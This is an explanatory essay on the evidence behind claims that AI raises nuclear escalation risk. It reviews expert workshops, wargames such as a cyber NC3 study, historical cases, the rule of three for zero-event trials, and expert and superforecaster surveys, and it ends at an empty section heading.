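# How Claims About AI and Nuclear Escalation Are Supported: Expert Judgement, Scenarios, Human Wargames and Historical Analogy

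## What is claimed about AI and nuclear escalation, and why direct evidence is missing

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and nuclear escalation is a rise that ends in the use of a nuclear weapon. Since the late 2010s, researchers have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear escalation more likely. The dangers they describe range from a computer that launches missiles on its own to a crisis in which AI sorts the warning data, advises leaders or steers non-nuclear weapons, and a human then orders a nuclear strike that would not otherwise have happened. Early work focused almost entirely on such dangers. Later writers have also seen ways for AI to lower the risk, according to McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study the US State Department commissioned from the research organisation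 CNA.

### Nuclear command and the places where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people and systems that warn of an attack, carry decisions and transmit launch orders. It includes radars, satellites, communication links, command posts and the officers who staff them. NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the national leader orders their use and never go off otherwise. These two demands conflict, and a state that worries about the first may weaken its protection on the second. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) gives two examples. A government might remove the electronic locks on its weapons for fear that hackers could jam them, or it might give lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions, which is called predelegation.

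From the late 1950s, the United States used a computer network called the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment to combine radar tracks of incoming bombers and direct interceptors towards them. American planners turned to computers for more of the work when missiles cut the flight time of an attack from hours to minutes. The question is therefore what newer AI would add to existing automation. It could enter a nuclear crisis at several points.

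One point of entry is warning and intelligence, where software can merge data from many sensors and flag what looks like preparation for an attack. Another is advice to leaders. McDonnell and colleagues describe decision-support systems that would sort information, point out patterns and, in more advanced forms, draw up options. Conventional autonomous weapons, such as drones that search for targets with little human direction, lie outside NC3 but could threaten an opponent's missile launchers or command posts. Cyber operations can steal data from nuclear systems or disrupt them. The last point of entry is launch, where a machine would hold some of the authority to fire.

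Militaries appear to use AI mostly for tasks far removed from nuclear launch. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear applications are a lower priority at the US Department of Defense, although work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The department has concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office functions, and it used AI for analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of low interest, but a secret nuclear project is unlikely to appear in published tenders, and McDonnell and colleagues found very little evidence either way in authoritative Chinese sources.

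### What nuclear powers have said about launch

Several governments have endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. Russian military writers take the same view, but McDonnell and colleagues note open questions about Perimetr, or "Dead Hand", a retaliatory system that reportedly allows some automated operation. In October 2026 India told a United Nations committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

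Some states have resisted a wider commitment. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, the resolution demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that integrate AI. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects with Washington's wider objection to global governance of AI. The difference between the two commitments matters because a state can keep the launch order under human control and still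 let a machine write the assessment that the human reads.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Eight days earlier, *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (김, 2026) had relayed a South China Morning Post report that limits on AI in nuclear command were a leading agenda item. According to *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), the declaration that followed reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought. The three leaders also promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The commitments listed in Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* do not mention AI.

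The AI Frontiers commentator thinks no leader would hand over the launch decision, because neither elected politicians nor autocrats give away the most important decision they could ever face. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have pointed to a reason a leader might. A threat of nuclear war may not be believed, since carrying it out could be suicidal, and an automated system would make the threat more credible by tying the leader's hands. They presented more than 100 sitting British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens with a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In one version humans controlled the strike, and in the other an automated system would respond to the intervention. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that the members of parliament were about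 9% more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence when the threat was automated, though most participants did not change their position. The experiment measured how people react to such a threat. It did not test whether a government would build the system or only claim to have it.

### Kinds of escalation

Deliberate escalation is escalation that someone chooses. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes how, for much of the Cold War, the United States expected Soviet forces to overrun NATO's armies in Europe quickly and planned to use nuclear weapons to prevent that defeat.

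Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way nobody foresaw. For example, a state seeking an advantage in a conventional war might plant malicious software in the network of its rival's conventional forces. If the software spreads into systems linked to nuclear weapons, the rival could conclude that its deterrent is under attack, and the war could become nuclear.

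Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction. McDonnell and colleagues imagine an AI system that passes launch authority to the highest surviving member of the chain of command. If that system malfunctions and a second system automatically sends launch orders, a nuclear weapon could be launched with little time for anyone to stop it.

Catalytic escalation is escalation between two states that a third party triggers, or that begins when one of the states is wrongly blamed for an act. For example, an outside group might break into one state's early-warning network during a crisis, and that state might mistake the intrusion for its opponent's first move.

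Writers define these categories differently. Acton treats the misattributed intrusion as one route to inadvertent escalation. A launch ordered by a leader who believes a false alarm is even harder to classify. It follows from a malfunction, but Schneider uses "accidental" only for cases in which the state made no choice to use nuclear weapons, and McDonnell and colleagues put escalation that results from leaders' decisions in a separate category. Two estimates of "accidental" risk may therefore cover different events.

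### The mechanisms that researchers propose

Most of the literature draws on a short list of ways in which AI might push a crisis upwards.

- Less time to decide. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, by the AI Frontiers commentator's account, and manoeuvring weapons with AI-enabled guidance could cut that to single digits. The usual name for this effect is time compression.
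- Overtrust in machine output. An early-warning system might label a loss of contact with several sensors as a probable attack when the cause is a technical fault, and officers who have come to rely on the system might pass the label on unquestioned.
- Fear that hidden forces can be found. Mobile missiles and submarines deter because an enemy cannot locate them all. If a government believes that AI has changed this, it may feel pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. Acton stresses that the belief alone is enough, whether or not the search would succeed.
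- Machine interactions that nobody intended. One program might give too much weight to a routine change in an adversary's force movements and feed the result to a second program that prepares strategic warnings, so that a small error reaches the leader as a confident alarm.
- Uncertainty over who acted, and why. Software planted for espionage can look like preparation for an attack, and working out its purpose and origin may take longer than the crisis allows.

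The third item concerns crisis stability, strategists' term for the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Several of the others can also have the opposite effect. Better sensors and faster transmission of orders could give leaders more time, and AI might make nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would reduce the pressure to fire early. McDonnell and colleagues list both possibilities and conclude that much depends on details such as the training data and the task.

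The related debate on cyber operations shows that plausible mechanisms can support opposite predictions when there is no evidence to test them. Schneider finds that literature full of contradictory suppositions. Some scholars argue that doubt about the security of NC3 would tempt a state to strike first, others that it would make the state hold back. Those who predict escalation reason mainly from theories of nuclear stability. Those who have examined how states actually responded to cyberattacks find little escalation, but the attacks they can study fell well short of nuclear war.

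### Why direct evidence is missing

The United States carried out the only nuclear attacks in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, when no other state had nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have fought since, as India and Pakistan did at Kargil in 1999, but no two states have used nuclear weapons against each other. McDonnell and colleagues also count no cases of accidental or unauthorised nuclear escalation. Historians therefore have no set of nuclear wars whose causes they could compare.

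No one has documented a nuclear crisis in which leaders relied on today's AI for warning or advice. The closest case in terms of technology is the 2026 Iran war, in which all parties used AI and US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the war offers evidence about the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting, but almost no evidence about how a nuclear-armed government behaves when such targeting threatens its arsenal.

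A short run of peaceful crises would not show that the risk is low. Suppose ten crises with AI in these roles had passed without nuclear use, and each had the same independent probability *p* of ending in it. The chance of ten peaceful outcomes is (1 − *p*)^10, which is about 5% when *p* = 26%. By the usual statistical standard, ten peaceful crises would therefore not rule out a risk of one in four per crisis. No such crises are on record, so the count supports neither the claim that AI makes nuclear war likely nor the claim that it is safe.

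Developers training AI systems face the same shortage of evidence. They have no data from a nuclear war, and crises are rare and unlike one another, so a system would learn mostly from peacetime data. Secrecy adds to the shortage, because governments rarely disclose how their warning systems work or how they have failed.

### What researchers use instead

Expert judgement is opinion, even when it is well informed or, as in some studies, expressed as a probability. The CNA team, for example, reviewed the literature, drew up a hypothetical list of the AI-enabled nuclear forces that the United States, Russia and China might field around 2035, and presented it to specialists at two day-long workshops. The specialists' task was to generate hypotheses, and many of the mechanisms described above come from work of this kind.

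A written scenario is a chain of invented events that leads from a starting crisis to nuclear use. It can show that an outcome is conceivable and expose a step that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how often a crisis would unfold that way.

A human wargame is a structured exercise in which people make the decisions of states or commanders in an invented conflict. The organisers write an opening situation, assign roles, give the players information and ask for their moves. In many games, a control team then works out the consequences and starts another round. A tabletop exercise is a wargame that relies on discussion. If the organisers run the game with many groups and change a single feature between them, such as whether a team has an AI weapon, that feature is the treatment, and a difference in the players' choices may show its effect. But the players know that no one will die,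 so real leaders might choose differently. This is the problem of external validity. Some researchers now use language models as players, which produces model outputs instead of human decisions.

Historical cases come from past crises and near-misses, which are events said to have come close to nuclear use without reaching it, such as a false alarm in an early-warning system. The people involved faced real danger without knowing the outcome, an advantage that no wargame can match. But their machines were of an earlier generation, so anyone who draws a lesson about AI from these cases has to argue that old and new equipment would affect a frightened government in the same way.

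## Turning a broad warning into a claim that evidence can bear on

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that AI in nuclear and related weapon systems could "increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation". No wargame or past crisis could contradict that sentence, because it leaves open which AI system is involved, whose decision it affects and how much the risk increases. A claim needs to specify the AI function, the decision-maker, the comparison case, the outcome and the conditions before evidence can bear on it.

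### Two claims made testable

Take the claim that less decision time makes leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI, so it needs a companion claim that some use of AI shortens the time. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) join the two in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, where they suggest that non-nuclear military AI may compress decision-making and so make miscalculation more likely. Whether AI shortens the time is a question about missiles, sensors and staff procedures. Whether a shorter time changes the decision is a question about people. A testable version of that second part might read:

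> During a conventional war between two nuclear-armed states, a president who receives a warning of an incoming nuclear strike is more likely to order a launch before the first warhead lands if AI-guided missiles leave 8 minutes to decide than if older missiles leave 20.

The comparison case is the same warning with more time. Comparing the 8-minute warning with no warning at all would mix the effect of the warning with the effect of the time limit. The claim would be wrong if presidents launched no more often with 8 minutes than with more time. They could conceivably launch less often, since a president with no time to check a warning might decide to wait.

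The other example is the claim that an unattributed attack by an autonomous system would draw two nuclear states into war. Johnson (2021) revives this idea, known as catalytic escalation, in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, but acknowledges that many consider it unworkable. The word "would" makes the claim too strong, because a single government that held back would refute it. "War" is also vague, since two nuclear-armed states can fight without using nuclear weapons.

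The comparison case is harder to choose here. Suppose a drone of unknown origin hits a naval base. If the government that owns the base cannot tell whether the drone chose its own target or a distant pilot chose it, autonomy cannot directly affect the response. It could still matter by making such attacks easier to mount or harder to trace, and Johnson does argue that third parties are finding it easier to trigger a conflict. The claim therefore also has two parts. One is that autonomous weapons make anonymous attacks more common. The other is about the response:

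> In a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, a government whose naval base suffers a drone attack is more likely to strike its rival within three days if nobody can identify the attacker than if the evidence points to a third party.

Johnson thinks the danger is greatest under "irrational (or sub-rational) conditions". A researcher would have to define those conditions before testing the claim. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could explain away any peaceful outcome by saying the leaders had been rational.

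### Possibility, propensity and probability

A claim of possibility holds that something could happen. One coherent scenario can support it, and so can a past event in which some of the steps occurred. In 2016 a news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that his country had nuclear weapons too, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. This shows that a senior official can react publicly to a threat nobody made, but not how often such a mistake would lead to the use of force. Workshops also mostly support claims of possibility. At a two-day meeting in Stockholm, for instance, SIPRI used three scenarios to discuss whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. The participants were diplomats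 and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Escalation propensity is how often a stated kind of decision-maker escalates under stated conditions. A claim about it gives a rate, such as "10 in 100 cabinets would launch on this warning if they had 8 minutes". Measuring that rate requires many comparable trials, which history rarely provides. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for studying rare events of this kind, and experiments with individuals can also yield rates. In both cases, the rate describes the people and the situation in the study.

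A probability claim states how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war over a period, usually a year. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), requested by the US Congress, defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be and the time horizon. Its committee noted that expert judgement is often all that analysts have. Experts can state a yearly figure directly, but no scenario, wargame or historical case can produce one by itself. The committee saw more promise in narrower comparisons, such as how far a design change would reduce a particular risk.

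### From one decision to a yearly risk

Analysts can also assemble a yearly probability from parts. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second report of the same project, describes the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities, in which each number is the chance of one step given the steps before it. For AI in a nuclear crisis, the chain is roughly:

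**added risk per year ≈ C × A × (E₁ − E₀)**

- C is the number of crises per year between nuclear-armed states.
- A is the chance that AI plays the stated role in such a crisis.
- E₁ is the chance that a crisis in which AI plays that role ends in nuclear use.
- E₀ is the chance that the same crisis would have ended in nuclear use without AI in that role.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one crisis every two years (C = 0.5), AI plays the role in 40% of them, E₁ is 3% and E₀ is 2%. The added risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. An analyst who forgot to subtract E₀ would get 0.6% and blame AI for wars that would have happened anyway. If AI gave leaders better information and E₁ were only 1%, the added risk would be −0.2% a year, which is a reduction.

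E₀ has to describe the same crises as E₁. If governments turned to AI mainly in their most dangerous confrontations, comparing those with milder ones would make AI look worse than it is. Errors also multiply, so if C, A and the difference between E₁ and E₀ could each be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 27.

The drone example needs a different first link, because an anonymous attack could start a crisis that would not otherwise have occurred. The analyst would therefore multiply the number of extra attacks per year by the chance that any given attack leads to nuclear use.

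Researchers have used such chains for nuclear war in general. Barrett and co-authors at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research group, estimated the probability of a crisis between the United States and Russia, the rate of false alarms and the probability that leaders would launch in response to one. Another model from the institute covers 14 scenarios. In six of them a state starts a nuclear war intentionally, and in eight it launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The modellers collected 60 historical incidents that may have threatened nuclear war, but did not estimate a probability.

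Most studies bear on only one link. The study of Chinese military tenders, for example, is evidence about A, because it concerns what a government wants to buy. Wargames usually address the difference between E₁ and E₀. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), a large example, studied cyberattacks on NC3 with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong rival. The organisers randomly assigned each team an "exploit" (a way to disable the rival's NC3), a "vulnerability" (a way for the rival to disable theirs), both or neither.

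In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory, and no team launched a nuclear attack. In the second, the rival invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. The share was 21% among teams with only the exploit, 11% among teams with both features, and zero among teams without an exploit. In the same scenario, 81% of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, so a study that counted alerts as escalation would report a rate nine times as high as one that counted only nuclear use.

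The scenario supplied the crisis and the organisers handed out the exploit, so the game provides no information about how often either would occur in reality. Reading the 9% as a yearly risk would mean assuming one such crisis every year, with cyber capabilities distributed as they were in the game.

### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the treatment caused the difference between its groups. Random assignment helps because it makes it unlikely that all the cautious players end up in one group. Schneider and colleagues also gave every team the same briefing, apart from the handouts on the exploit and the vulnerability. There was no opposing team, and nobody decided the consequences of a move. Tecott (2022), reviewing the paper by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues in *Article Review 157*, notes that the staff who decide those consequences sometimes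 push a game in the direction they want. Having nobody in that role removed this risk.

If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% was around six teams and 11% around three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. If the exploit made no difference, all nine or so nuclear attacks would come from teams with an exploit well under 1% of the time.

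External validity is how well a result applies to the real decisions it is meant to represent. The players in this game spent about three hours on two scenarios and made one set of decisions in each. About 71% were American, and 16% reported specific nuclear expertise. The designers made the cyber exploit more powerful than real ones are likely to be, so that a finding of no effect would be persuasive. This makes the effects they did find harder to apply to weaker, more realistic exploits.

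Tecott distinguishes external validity from ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a test mirrors behaviour in the real world. A wargame may feel more real than a survey but still be far removed from a decision that could kill millions. A result may also depend on the particular scenario that leads to the crisis. The features that immerse players in a game can also make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. To isolate the effect of time, a test of the decision-time claim could use a very simple game in which two sets of teams receive the same warning, but one set has 8 minutes to respond and the other has 20.

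### What zero nuclear attacks can rule out

The risk of nuclear attack may not be negligible even if a study records none. Surgeons face the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule from the statistician Hanley: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

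The rule extends the calculation for the ten imaginary crises above to *n* independent trials, each with probability *p* of the event. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for *n* above 30, since 3/*n* is somewhat too high for smaller *n*.

| Trials with no event | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper limit |
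|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Zero attacks in 20 games is therefore compatible with an attack rate as high as about 15%, and zero in 100 games with a rate as high as 3%. These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The same results are also compatible with a rate of one in a million, so citing 15% as the risk is as large a mistake as citing zero.

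None of the 115 teams attacked in the first cyber scenario, which puts an upper limit of 2.6% on the attack rate. The limits for single groups are much higher. If the groups were equal in size, fewer than 30 teams had only the vulnerability. None of those teams attacked in the second scenario, but that result is compatible with an attack rate of about 10%, close to the 11% among teams with both features.

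The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the chances in another. The members of a team decide together, so each team counts as one trial, and the cyber game had 115 trials in its first scenario. Dividing 3 by the 580 players would give a limit of 0.5%, which is far too low. The researchers also could not double the number of trials by counting each team once per scenario, because a team that is cautious in one scenario is likely to be cautious in the other.

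"Same conditions" means that the chance of the event is equal in every trial. The cyber game's players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, graduate students in Massachusetts and nuclear specialists at Sandia National Laboratories. The 2.6% limit applies to the average across this mix of players, and the rate among heads of government could be higher. The historical record has the same problem. Eighty years without nuclear use after 1945 would give a limit of just under 4% a year, but only if the risk was the same every year, including the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

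More trials do not help if they all share the same flaw. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions of the game. In the third, the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, but even a thousand peaceful runs of the first version would have put no limit on the risk of nuclear escalation in the third. League and Dawson argue that repeated runs of one model make the answer more precise without correcting an error that all the runs share.

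Comparing two groups is harder still. Suppose 20 teams have 8 minutes to respond to a warning, another 20 teams have 20 minutes, and no team launches. The true launch rate in either group could still be as high as about 14%, so the shorter deadline might raise the chance of a launch by ten percentage points, lower it by ten or make no difference. To find out, the researchers would need either many more teams or a scenario severe enough that some teams launch. They should work out how many teams they need before the first game.

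## Weighing expert workshops and probability estimates

A policy workshop is a closed meeting, usually lasting a day or two, at which an institute asks a dozen or more specialists to discuss questions or invented scenarios. The organisers choose the participants, often their own colleagues and contacts. Afterwards, the organisers decide which points mattered, combine them with the published literature and write a report. The participants do not usually vote, so the report's findings are the organisers' interpretation of the discussion.

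### RAND's workshops of 2017

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, held in May and June 2017. The workshops were about how AI might stabilise or destabilise relations between nuclear powers by 2040.

Sixteen people attended the first meeting, many of them RAND researchers. They started from four scenarios: Russia gains a large lead in nuclear arms, China catches up with Russia and the United States, Pakistan uses nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. They filled in details of each country's forces and looked for places where AI might be useful. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable. But all four scenarios assumed that relations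 had already worsened, and a group given calmer scenarios might have discussed other things.

The second meeting brought together 19 AI researchers and nuclear specialists. One small group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed because it thought states would be able to fool the tracking software. This group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. The 15 participants in the third meeting, some of them US officials, discussed how to respond. They suggested attacking the sensors and communication links that feed a tracking system, but reached no consensus on fooling the AI, possibly because most of them did not know the technique.

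In the first of their two examples, Geist and Lohn consider an attacker who uses AI to find mobile missile launchers. A launcher can drive away between the last sighting and the arrival of a warhead, so better image recognition solves only part of the problem. By RAND's calculations, which other analysts can check, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a flight time of ten minutes to be confident of destroying one launcher, whereas one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough.

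The second example, an AI adviser on escalation, rests much more on opinion. The adviser would have no connection to the launchers, but leaders might come to trust it as much as they would a human one. Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could imagine getting used to the idea, and opinions seemed to divide by age. An enemy might corrupt the adviser's training data or feed it misleading inputs, but a well-tested adviser could reduce human error.

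Geist and Lohn sort opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage some of them, or at least appear to, and wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to trick the software, which could make a crisis safer or more dangerous. Geist and Lohn do not say how many people belonged to each camp. They acknowledge that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical in their fields, so the Complacent view may have been underrepresented.

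Participants appeared to agree that advanced AI could severely weaken nuclear stability, but they disagreed about how and why, which makes the agreement weaker than it sounds. Some expected AI to find the enemy's missile launchers, while others expected the enemy to fool it. They cannot both be right about the launchers, so any single mechanism had fewer supporters than the general conclusion.

Geist and Lohn used 2040 only as the end of the period under discussion, and wrote that they could not predict which of their scenarios, if any, would happen. Browne's *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns* said that AI could result in a nuclear war by that year, which keeps the "could" but makes 2040 read like a date for the war. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* described the two examples more carefully, though it too ended with World War III.

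### Later workshops and their shared sources

CNA's 2023 study was more explicit about its method. McDonnell and colleagues stated their starting assumptions, including that the most likely paths to nuclear use run through a major conventional war. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, by contrast, forecasters with strong track records thought an accident or a response to a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation in 2022. Because CNA stated its assumption, readers can at least ask what the workshops might have discussed without it.

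The CNA team sorted its results into ways AI could raise nuclear risk, such as loss of human skill; ways it could lower that risk, such as better protection against accidental or unauthorised use; and uses whose effect is uncertain, such as decision support. This is more balanced than RAND's general conclusion, but the summary of findings doesn't weight the items, and one that raises the risk could outweigh all those that lower it. The report appeared in April 2023, but the project's reporting period ended in February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

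At the more recent Stockholm workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation, SIPRI researchers led sessions to develop specific measures to reduce the risk. The institute announced a publication based on the discussions. Its other recent reports use different sources. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* draws on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) examines conflicts that spread across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and finds that governments have not thoroughly explored the dangers.

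These reports also borrow from one another. Chernavskikh and Palayer's 2025 SIPRI paper cites two earlier SIPRI publications for its claim that AI may speed up threat detection and response in a crisis. One of these, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. The CNA team began with a literature review that included Geist and Lohn. A reader who treats each new report as separate confirmation may therefore be counting the same expert discussions several times. A later report strengthens the case only if it adds new evidence, such as a timed exercise with warning officers.

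Defenders of workshops reply that workshops are meant to find mechanisms, not to measure how often they operate. RAND's second meeting supports them, because the AI researchers raised an objection that the nuclear specialists might have missed. A survey that asked only nuclear specialists for a number would probably not have uncovered it. But this defence applies only to claims about mechanisms, such as "AI could help an attacker find mobile launchers unless the defender fools the software." Geist and Lohn's conclusion that AI has "significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability" also implies something about the size of the risk, which their discussions did not measure.

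### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a procedure for gathering judgements from people with relevant knowledge. Many versions ask for probabilities, partly because words are vague. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recall that US military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described this as "a fair chance" to President Kennedy, who reportedly took it to mean that the odds were good.

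A structured elicitation usually begins with each expert writing down an estimate alone. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number a person hears. The experts then exchange reasons and may revise their estimates. In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, the experts answer questionnaires without meeting. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the group repeats the process for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The estimates often move closer together, but the experts may be converging on a majority view that is wrong.

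The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day, in-person workshops held in 2024, where 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts considered crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Every scenario took place in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. Participants privately estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next, such as from a nuclear alert to nuclear use in the region. They then discussed why it might escalate, without revealing their estimates, which they could change until they handed them in.

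The organisers attributed most of the extraordinary uncertainty in the estimates to real disagreement about how escalation works, including which routes are most likely and how much the opening crisis matters. A workshop report might have described the same group as agreeing that escalation is a serious danger. The estimates also depend on the definition of nuclear use, which covered any detonation outside a state's own territory, even a test in a remote place. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a conflict to cross the nuclear threshold.

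The method of combining experts' answers can change the result. Suppose five experts put the chance that a given crisis turns nuclear at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1%, but the highest estimate pulls the mean up to 9.3%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the median will not know that one expert said 40%.

A more demanding approach gives extra weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version. Experts answer the questions of interest, along with others from the same field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each of the latter, they might give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. If an expert's confidence is justified, about nine in ten ranges should contain the answer. If only five out of ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because ranges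 that each had a 90% chance of containing the answer would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time.

Cooke's method multiplies a score for this kind of accuracy by a score for how informative the ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Experts who score too low on accuracy receive no weight. The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. For AI and nuclear weapons, an analyst could ask about false-alarm rates in civilian warning systems or the results of missile tests, but no test question can show who is good at predicting whether a president will launch.

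### The largest survey of nuclear experts

Williams and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, ran what they describe as the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk. They first interviewed 13 senior specialists to find questions on which experts disagreed. They recruited experts by emailing 514 specialists, advertising through professional networks, and asking the people they reached to suggest others, including two who would disagree with them. In spring 2024, 110 experts completed the first of two questionnaires, as did 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

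For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A sample of the US public gave 10%.

This is a much narrower event than nuclear escalation. A war in which one nuclear weapon killed 100,000 people would not count, so anyone who answered 5% should give nuclear use a probability of at least 5%. Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys that used other definitions, including one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1997, one for the US senator Richard Lugar in 2005, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

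| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Same event | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
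| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | about 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Same event | 41 superforecasters | 1% | about 0.05% |

The yearly figures differ by a factor of more than 40, and much of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Someone could accurately quote Lugar's survey for a frightening number or the superforecasters for a reassuring one.

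The gap between experts and superforecasters in 2024 is harder to explain, because both groups answered the same question. Experts may know of dangers that generalists miss. People who already worry about nuclear war may also be more likely to make a career of studying it. The medians alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Most of the panel lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few of the experts were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although the survey asked about wars in all three regions.

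### Why nobody can check the forecasts

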